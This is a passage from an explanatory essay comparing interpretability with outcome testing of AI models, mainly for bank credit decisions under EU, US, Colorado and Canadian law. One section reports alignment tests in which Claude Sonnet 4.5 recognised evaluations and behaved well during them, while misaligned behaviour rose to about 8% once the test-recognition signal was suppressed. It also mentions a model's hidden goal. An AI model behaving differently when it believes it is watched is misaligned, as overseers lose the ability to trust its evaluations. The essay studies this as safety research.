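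Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to look inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which studies patterns across many units at once and changes them to alter the model's behaviour. Hendrycks has helped develop this approach, so he too has a stake in the outcome. By their account, it has helped make models more honest and more resistant to attacks. If it works as well as they believe, moving people to it from mechanistic research would improve robustness and alignment. Norvig's and LeCun's positions, by contrast, relied on testing a system's outputs.

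### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had worked on the ambitious programme, reached a similar view of its results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, and Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses a practical safety problem, finds a measurable task that resembles it, and tries the simplest methods first, even if they have little to do with interpretability.

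The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal values with few features. The score improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant for safety. The researchers learned more when they applied the features to practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier based on a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. A more interpretable system is therefore not necessarily more robust. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including a model's hidden goal.

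The team's best example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. A steering vector is a pattern of internal values, associated with some property, that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's own. Anthropic's researchers derived one for recognising tests from just two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

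In this case, work on the model's internals improved outcome testing by showing that the ordinary test result was falsely reassuring. An organisation that had moved all its interpretability researchers to testing might have run more tests and still reported 0%. The 8% figure needs some caution because changing a model's internal values can have side effects. Google DeepMind says a central difficulty in such work is checking that the behaviour depended on recognising the test and wasn't caused by the intervention.

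The example also supports part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case. Researchers had put effort into sparse autoencoders, but these did no better than the steering vector, and nobody needed a detailed explanation of the model to get the result. The steering vector is the simpler method, and it is close to the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. But interpretability researchers applied it, and Google DeepMind regards their experience with models' internal values as one reason the project suited them.

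Google DeepMind's decision is a clear example of effort moving from ambitious attempts at explanation to practical work on alignment. However, this was one team's choice, and the team doesn't say that other researchers should stop trying to reverse-engineer models. It regards that work as one of several approaches that might succeed.

### What an argument from opportunity cost needs

Deciding where to put the next engineer requires comparing what that engineer would add in each place, but complaints about overinvestment are often based on what a field has achieved so far. Suppose four people at the bank work on explanation and six on testing, and the table shows how many serious faults each additional person finds in a year.

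| Work | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Testing | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The explanation team finds 20 faults, an average of 5 per person, while the testing team finds 24, an average of only 4. The bank should still move its fourth explainer to testing, where she would find 2 faults instead of 1. It should not move the first explainer, who finds 12. A disappointing total can also mislead, if the next person in a field could use a method that earlier people lacked.

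The numbers in the table also depend on the teams working independently. In the pneumonia study, reading a model revealed a dangerous rule about asthma, and once doctors knew the rule, they could test other models for it. Moving the person who reads the model away from that work would then make the testers less productive as well.

Amodei and Hendrycks and Hiscott all recommend changing how the field divides its resources, but they don't estimate these quantities. Amodei bases his recommendation on how much good interpretability could do if it succeeded in time, while Hendrycks and Hiscott base theirs on its past results. Google DeepMind makes the most specific claim, that one more interpretability researcher is likely to achieve more by working on practical tasks with modern models. It supports this with examples and the team's experience rather than a measured return. The claim also compares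 two ways of doing interpretability, so it doesn't show whether the same person would do more good in fairness or robustness research.

Exercises with planted faults could supply part of the missing evidence. An organisation could give similar teams the same model and the same amount of time, let some use interpretability tools and others only tests of behaviour, and count the faults each team finds. Repeating this with larger teams would show how much each extra person adds. A funder choosing between research fields would still have to decide how many wrongly refused loans matter as much as one hidden goal in a language model.

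## What do laws require: explanation, performance or both?

Laws already require some of the work of writing refusal letters and testing the network, so a bank can't freely choose how many engineers to assign to each. A legal duty may concern the reasons a bank gives to the person it refused, results such as accurate predictions or similar refusal rates across groups, or records that let a regulator or court check the bank's explanation later. European law requires some of each, in different texts and from different companies. In the United States, two changes in 2026 cut back duties about discriminatory results but kept duties to give reasons or notices.

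### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 permits them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must still let an applicant give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h) she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

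Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The explanation dialogues* that this right appears by name only in the recitals, the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. Recital 71, which names the right, also makes demands about results, asking organisations to use appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects. The binding articles require accurate personal data and fair processing, but they set no standard for how accurate a model's predictions must be.

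Credit scoring exposed a gap in Article 22, because one company often calculates the score and another refuses the customer. After a woman was refused a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her her score and a general outline of its method. It argued that it owed her no more because the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in December 2023. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in granting or ending a contract. Otherwise, the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, so the customer might get no explanation from either.

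The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. In the experiments on explanations, many people spent only seconds on advice they already agreed with. But SCHUFA was an outside agency, so the case doesn't settle how independent a loan officer's judgment must be when the network belongs to her own bank.

### What CK could demand from Dun & Bradstreet

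The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The agency had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This was too little to show how it had reached the score, and it also seemed to be untrue. The information she received suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The city of Vienna still declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already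 disclosed enough, so CK sued again.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the agency's account was accurate.

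The CJEU set a different standard, holding that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to give one. The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

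A printout of the network's weights would therefore fail, while the bank might comply by saying "we would have lent with an income of 34,000 instead of 30,000". The bank doesn't have to replace the network with an interpretable model, but the words "actually applied" require each explanation to be faithful. Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed a looser standard, which would let a stated share of explanations be wrong.

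CK is entitled to see the profile the agency used, and to an explanation of why it differed from the one it sent her. If the agency believes this would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. An Austrian rule generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

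With the expert's list of scores, CK could also have looked for a gap between groups. Such an outcome test needs scores for many people under one formula and some information about those people. But the right the Court recognised covers only the use of her own data. The bank in the earlier example could therefore satisfy Article 15(1)(h) in every refusal letter, and the gap between groups A and B could still go undiscovered.

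### Consumer credit when a person makes the decision

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, gives many borrowers a broader right than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions that a computer in effect makes alone. The directive covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, including those in which a bank's loan officers read the network's advice and then decide.

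Under Article 18, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her without delay if it used automated processing and how she can contest the outcome.

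The same article requires a lender to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other finances, and prohibits it from taking data from social networks. The lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. This is loosely a duty about results, since the loan depends on a prediction, but the directive doesn't specify how often the prediction must be right.

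### The AI Act's duties side by side

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties on explanation, accuracy, robustness and bias in one law. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it, though a bank that builds and uses its own network is both.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
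|---|---|---|
| 10: data | Provider | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, and a search for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination |
| 13: transparency | Provider, to the deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret and use properly, with instructions that state its accuracy and limits |
| 14: human oversight | Provider, through the design | People who can understand the system's limits, notice problems, and override or stop it |
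| 15: accuracy and robustness | Provider | An appropriate level of accuracy, and resistance to errors and attacks |
| 86: explanation | Deployer, to the affected person | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same list of uses.

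Several of these articles combine explanation and performance. Article 13 is about transparency, but much of what the provider must disclose is test results, including accuracy figures and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Article 15 also covers deliberately altered inputs, so a bank whose network reads scanned payslips would have to consider that an applicant might change a few pixels.

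Article 14 includes a warning about overreliance, or automation bias, and calls for overseers to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. But the evidence that explanations reduce overreliance is weak, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A bank could give its officers an attribution chart and a training course without learning whether their decisions had improved.

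Article 10 regulates the data more than the decisions. It sets no measure of group fairness and no maximum gap, so a bank could examine its data carefully and still refuse one group far more often. Whether that is lawful depends mainly on discrimination law. Under the EU's race equality directive, a neutral criterion that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the bank can justify it objectively. The postcode rule from the earlier example could break that law even if every applicant received a perfect explanation. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes the problem easier to find by allowing providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had called for something similar seven years earlier.

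The Act does not rank accuracy, robustness, transparency and freedom from bias, so it does not specify what the bank should prefer when resisting attacks lowers ordinary accuracy, or when narrowing a gap between groups means refusing more people who would repay. Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to a rule by requiring the provider to consider how the requirements interact and to find "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the provider's decisions about any trade-offs it made to comply.

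When the aims conflict, the provider chooses between them and must record the choice. A regulator can request the documentation and question the choice, but the refused applicant has no general right to see the documentation. The provider can't weigh the explanation she can claim under Article 86 against these aims, because Article 9 refers only to the requirements for the system itself. A bank therefore couldn't withhold her explanation on the ground that its network is more accurate than a readable model. But Article 86 requires less than a full account of the network, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

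### American credit law

American lenders have for decades had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses an application to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the main rules on what those reasons must include. The creditor can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) doesn't fix the number of reasons, but discourages giving more than four.

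A European applicant given an explanation like the CJEU's example might learn that she needed an income of 34,000, while an American applicant might read only the word "income".

The commentary also describes two ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those who only just passed. The two methods can rank the factors differently. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for payment history. If all applicants average 35 and 22, she is 15 points short on income and 12 short on payment history, so income ranks first. If those who just passed average 25 and 20, she is 5 short on income and 10 short on payment history, so payment history ranks first. With dozens of factors, the choice of comparison can determine which four appear in her letter.

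A deep network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the bank needs another method that gives substantially similar results. SHAP is a natural candidate because it also compares an applicant with an average. But the bank again has to choose the comparison group, and an applicant who doesn't know which group it chose can't tell what the reasons mean.

A 2023 CFPB circular on AI stated that creditors using complex models may not pick reasons from the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons don't accurately reflect why they refused the applicant. A passage that Compliance Alliance reproduces adds that this holds even when the real factors would surprise consumers, for example because an algorithm used data from outside their credit files. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex models in May 2025, so banks no longer have the regulator's clear statement of how Regulation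 B applies to deep networks. Regulation B itself still requires banks that use such networks to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant.

The rules on results changed more. Under the "effects test", also called disparate impact, a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the test from Regulation B on 22 April 2026 and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise such liability. Under the new commentary, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, neutral criteria break the rule only if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

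Under the effects test, applicants could have started a claim by showing the gap that the postcode rule caused between groups A and B, and the bank would have had to defend the rule. Under the new wording, they would have to show that the bank used postcodes in order to disadvantage group B. If a network found the pattern by itself, the bank may have had no such intention. The bank still owes each refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and "collateral" would be a correct one.

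American federal credit law, as the CFPB now reads it, requires an explanation for each applicant but doesn't forbid unintended gaps between groups. This is nearly the reverse of what Norvig and Weinberger recommended. Regulation B contained both a duty to explain and a ban on such gaps for decades, so the first didn't displace the second. The bureau said it dropped the ban because the text of the Act doesn't mention effects.

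The change may not last, because it is being challenged in court. Two fair-lending groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. Both companies help lenders analyse their lending, and SolasAI's software looks for bias in credit models, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest in the old test. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that the amended rule was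 still in effect in early November. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, for which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, so a mortgage lender would be unwise to stop comparing refusal rates.

### Colorado replaces prevention with disclosure

Colorado made a similar change at state level. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* explains that the state's 2024 AI act required organisations that used AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Businesses objected to the act's broad duties to manage risks and assess impacts, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. The state repealed the act before those duties took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Governor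 Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and that it starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services. The company that makes a tool must tell the organisations that use it what it is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it shouldn't be used. A bank that uses such a tool must tell applicants beforehand. If the bank refuses someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the tool's name, version and maker, and the types and sources of personal data the tool used.

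From this, the applicant learns a good deal about the tool but not necessarily why she was refused. She can ask for a human review, which the bank must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law requires that the reviewer, not the applicant, have access to enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". The reviewer must also have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output. These requirements demand more than a signature on a form, and they address the deference to a tool that proved hard to prevent in the experiments.

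Applicants can correct false personal data but can't demand correction of a score or prediction. The bank need not reveal trade secrets, but it must tell the applicant if it withholds something for this reason. Under the CJEU's ruling, a European company would have to show the secret to an authority or court, but the disclosure rules in Colorado's law have no such procedure.

A lender that already sends a Regulation B notice doesn't need to send a second letter if the first also meets Colorado's requirements. Since Regulation B doesn't require the notice to describe the role of an automated tool, the lender would probably have to add a few lines. Colorado's attorney general must issue detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and these may require more.

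Banks must keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the state is unlikely to check many explanations against the models behind them.

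Colorado's new act leaves the state's anti-discrimination law in place, lets courts divide fault between the maker and the user of a tool, and states that using such a tool is no defence. But there is no longer a general duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains. Banks that test their approval rates by group will now do so to avoid losing lawsuits, so a bank that expects no lawsuit has less reason to test. Insurers are an exception because they remain under an older state law that prohibits unfair discrimination by predictive models.

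### Canada leaves the level of explanation to risk

Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers models, including AI, that a bank uses for its own finances or to assess customers. Institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate each one by risk, and match the testing, documentation and monitoring to the rating.

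The guideline requires institutions to consider explainability and bias alongside performance. How much explanation a model needs depends on what the bank uses it for and how much harm an error could do. The bank answers to its supervisor, and the guideline gives a refused customer no right to a letter explaining the refusal. This helps with faults that appear only across many cases, because the supervisor can ask for records on all of them, but it does little for a customer whose file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment.

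### Can technical explanations satisfy these duties?

Most of these laws don't specify a method for meeting the duty to explain. State and colleagues asked legal experts whether some common explanation methods would meet the GDPR's requirements. They showed the experts several explanations of a hypothetical bank's automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrasting examples (similar applicants who received a different decision). They collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals.

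The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision. The CJEU used the same test in CK's case. Nine people chosen for their expertise can't show what lawyers in general think, but they can point out problems that engineers overlook. One problem they raised was that the bank and the applicant may want different things from an explanation, and the bank chooses the method.

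In 2026 Górski was harsher, calling technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The phrase would be fair if regulators accepted a SHAP chart as proof that a bank had explained its decision. The earlier experiments showed that such a chart can leave out the bias that drives a model, and that two sound methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Regulation B is exposed to the second problem because it lets lenders choose between comparisons that may lead to different principal reasons.

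The criticism is weaker against the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested. "We would have lent with an income of 34,000" is a claim about what the system does, and an authority can test it by entering 34,000 and running the system again. The bank may still choose the most convenient of several true statements, such as one about income when a small change in the applicant's debts would also have been enough. To prevent this, an authority could vary the debts too. Both tests require access to the version of the system that the bank used for the refusal, so an authority can check even a one-sentence explanation only if the bank has kept adequate records.

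## Can an institution be held to account without explaining its model?

An authority with access to a bank's records may be able to penalise it without knowing the reasons for any single decision, for example if the bank refuses one group far more often than others and can't defend the difference. An explanation is necessary to settle some complaints but almost useless for others. Scholars who disagree about the value of explanations often have different complaints in mind.

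### The parts of accountability

Holding an institution such as a bank to account requires someone who must answer for its decisions, a body able to judge the answer, evidence, and consequences if the answer is bad. An explanation of the model is one kind of evidence and can't replace the other three.

It isn't always obvious who is accountable for a lending decision, because a credit agency may calculate the score, a software company may host the model, and the bank may set the threshold. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of this kind and points out that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model or which threshold produced the result. Documentation can identify the person responsible if it records who approved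 the model and who chose the threshold, which neither a feature attribution nor an outcome test shows.

The body that judges an institution needs expertise and access. A court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. Financial supervisors are developing their own tools. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, consulted on 12 practices for using AI responsibly (FSB, 2026). One of its case studies is Project Noor, in which the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and authorities from Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia are to build prototype tools for examining banks' models. A supervisor with such tools would depend less on explanations chosen by the bank.

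The evidence this body needs depends on the complaint.

| Complaint against the bank | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| It counted someone else's missed payment against me | An explanation of my decision, and my file |
| It refuses people in group B too often | An outcome test by group |
| It can't reproduce my score | Records of the inputs, model version and threshold |
| It shouldn't use postcodes at all | A justification of the policy |

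*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which also shows why the decision was right. "We refused you because of your postcode" may be an accurate explanation, but it gives the applicant no reason to think the bank should use postcodes.

Consequences depend on the law and on whether anyone enforces it, which Colorado's tiny budget for its new disclosure law makes doubtful there.

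### Arguments that explanation is often unnecessary

The best-known argument for relying on tests comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) compares black-box systems with drugs, much as LeCun did, citing lithium, a mood stabiliser whose mechanism is still uncertain. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so he considers it more important to verify that a treatment or diagnostic system works than to explain how.

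A convincing explanation can also be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found in 1989 that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. Doctors had a sensible explanation of how the treatment worked, and learned of the harm only from the trial.

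In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar argument about current explanation methods. They doubt that a heat map or any other post-hoc explanation can reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from other places. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases.

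These arguments are strong where someone can observe the results. A hospital can find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Validation also shows how well a system works across a population, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to approve it, but a particular patient can't use it to find out whether the hospital entered the wrong blood test.

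Under strict liability, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain, someone who causes an injury must pay for it even if they did nothing wrong, so their reasons don't matter. American law applies this rule to certain product defects, partly because manufacturers are better able than customers to inspect and test what they sell. A similar rule could work when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but it would work badly for loans, because a wrongful refusal leaves no visible injury. The applicant would first have to prove that the bank should have lent to her, and to do that she might need to know why it refused.

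Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) ask in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* whether people hold machines to a higher standard than each other. People don't expect a judge to describe the activity of her neurons. She explains her decision by citing the facts and aims she considered, and her account may be wrong. Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding far more detail from an algorithm would be unfair, and that an explanation at the level people use with one another should normally be enough.

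This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a network's weights. It doesn't show that the bank may refuse people without giving any reasons, because people must sometimes explain their decisions too. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an American judge must explain a criminal sentence, so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error, but that nobody can force a jury to explain why it believed a witness. One reason for exempting juries is that public scrutiny might push jurors towards popular but legally incorrect decisions. That reason doesn't apply to a network, which isn't subject to social pressure. A faulty network can also harm more people than a prejudiced loan officer, because it can make the same mistake about every applicant and she only harms those she deals with.

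The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A translation program doesn't have to explain its choice of words if the translation is good. Where a decision does require an explanation, Robbins argued, machine learning becomes redundant. The OsloMet university blog post *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* illustrates this with a loan. To judge whether the bank refused someone for a good reason, we need to know which reasons are acceptable. But if we know that debt is an acceptable reason and race is not, we could write a rule such as "refuse anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2" instead of using machine learning.

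The catch is weaker than it looks, because the directors may know which reasons are acceptable without knowing how much weight to give each one. They may agree that income, debts and payment history are all legitimate considerations but not know whether one missed payment should matter more than an extra 5,000 of debt. A model can learn that from past loans, and an explanation can still show whether it used something the directors had ruled out. This objection doesn't affect Robbins's first point, although people may disagree about which decisions need explaining. The OsloMet post adds that a low-stakes decision may turn out to have consequences that someone should answer for.

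### Rights that few people can use

Edwards and Veale (2018) make a more practical objection in *Enslaving the Algorithm*. They accept that a right to an explanation can be useful, but warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right gives people the illusion of a remedy without leaving them better off. They compare it with online consent. People can in theory refuse to share their data, but they rarely read privacy policies and can't negotiate them, so their consent has become a formality that protects the company.

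European law already let people ask organisations for their personal data, and Edwards and Veale report that few ordinary people did so. The requests take time and persistence, and mainly journalists and people who knew how the company organised its data used them effectively. Data protection authorities were supposed to help but often lacked staff and expertise. An explanation may also come too late, after the person asking has lost a job or a flat.

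Suppose 2% of the refused applicants in the earlier loan example ask for a full explanation. That is 4 of the 200 from group A and 7 of the 350 from group B. All 11 learn that they offered too little collateral. Even if they compared letters, they couldn't calculate a refusal rate, because the people who got loans had no reason to ask. Edwards and Veale conclude that individual challenges won't expose this kind of bias.

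Edwards and Veale wrote that people in the EU generally lacked class actions, which would let many of them sue together. That partly changed in 2023, when EU countries had to start letting approved organisations bring collective cases, including for breaches of data protection law. Such an organisation could demand statistics that no single applicant would think to request. Edwards and Veale also recommend checks that don't depend on complaints, such as assessing a system's likely effects before anyone uses it.

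The bank's interests are another obstacle. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck, von Luxburg and colleagues (2022) apply von Luxburg's point about adversarial settings to legal duties. A bank that may choose its explanation method can favour itself without saying anything demonstrably false, and a regulator will find it hard to object. The argument therefore applies even if the bank attempts no deliberate deception of the kind used in the experiments on LIME and SHAP.

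Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go furthest, identifying four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, letting people challenge it, respecting their autonomy, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanations of AI decisions for ordinary people serve only the last of these well. A judge who must write down her reasons may think more slowly and carefully, and she cares what her colleagues will think of them, whereas a network's prediction doesn't change because another program will explain it later. A fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong decision, and language models can write fluent explanations for wrong answers.

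The comparison with a judge leaves out the bank's directors, who decide whether to use the network, what to train it on and whom to refuse. Unlike the network, they care about their reputations, so having to give reasons for those choices could make them more careful, as it does a judge. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that there may be some effect on designers and others around a model, but expect it to be small. Their argument is therefore stronger against sending applicants a SHAP chart than against making directors justify their lending policy.

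### What someone needs to contest a decision

The case for explanation is strongest when a person thinks the institution has made a mistake about her. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society usually demands reasons when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, there is some benefit in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is reason to suspect an error. For example, an investor may owe an explanation for losing a client's money, but not for losing his own.

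A refused applicant easily meets the first two conditions, since the decision affects her and the bank could still lend to her. The third is harder to meet, because if the bank has mixed up her file with someone else's, she may have no reason to suspect it until she reads the explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly solve this by counting distrust of the decision-maker as a reason when the stakes are high and the decision-maker could gain from behaving badly. That would cover many decisions by banks and welfare offices, even when there is no sign that a particular decision was wrong.

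Wasserman Rozen and colleagues themselves explain why reasons matter for a fair procedure. Someone who knows the reasons for a decision can prepare a better reply and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. Giving reasons also shows respect for her as a person who can understand and criticise the decision, even if she has no right of appeal. Testing outcomes serves neither purpose. A welfare office might show that 98% of its decisions are correct, but a claimant among the other 2% would still need to know what to dispute.

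They object that most explanation methods produce a clue that an expert must interpret, rather than an explanation a layperson can use. This is true of many charts. But a clue can be enough for someone who knows her own circumstances, like the applicant who reads that she missed a payment in March but has the receipt.

Outcome tests and explanations can also work in sequence. In most American discrimination cases, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the person complaining must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In certain areas, such as jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or sex can be enough to shift the burden. The outcome test then identifies a disparity that the institution has to explain. This deals with the main weakness of each kind of evidence, since no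 applicant has to detect the pattern from her own letter, and the institution can't leave the statistics unexplained.

The institution might claim it can no longer explain a decision because it didn't keep the data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts can already respond to missing records by drawing conclusions against the side that could have provided the information, or by holding it liable for unreasonable record-keeping. If courts did this consistently, a bank would have a financial reason to store each application and the version of the network that scored it.

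The FSB's proposals combine these positions. They treat explainability as a means of ensuring accountability, checking that a model's design is sound and complying with the law, but "not an end in itself". A bank might accept a less explainable model for detecting fraud, while credit decisions may warrant more explainability because of their effect on customers. Where explainability is limited, the bank should compensate with other controls, such as stress tests, comparison with a rival model and tighter limits on use. If those can't reduce the risk enough, it should consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse.

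### What exposed the fault in four public cases

Four well-known public systems give an idea of which evidence matters in practice.

| System | Type of model | What exposed the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk scores, Florida | Score designed by experts | Journalists' comparison of scores with later arrests | Courts kept using COMPAS |
| Teacher ratings, Houston | Statistical model of pupils' test scores | Teachers' inability to check their ratings | The school district limited its use of the ratings |
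| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Self-learning risk model | Parents' complaints, press reports and official inquiries | The government resigned |
| Welfare-fraud checks, Amsterdam | Additive model | The city's own tests and pilot | The city abandoned the system |

None of the four cases is known to have involved deep learning. The Dutch tax authority's model, described as "self-learning", comes closest, but the term means only that the model learned from data, as many simpler models do. The cases are therefore better evidence about institutions than about deep networks.

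In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among those who weren't rearrested, the score had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica found this without seeing the secret formula. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups, which is a different measure of fairness. Explaining the formula couldn't have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which errors matter most. ProPublica's test was good evidence, but it didn't force anyone to change the system. The same year, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges go on considering COMPAS scores, with written warnings, although the defendant who had appealed couldn't see how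 the company calculated his.

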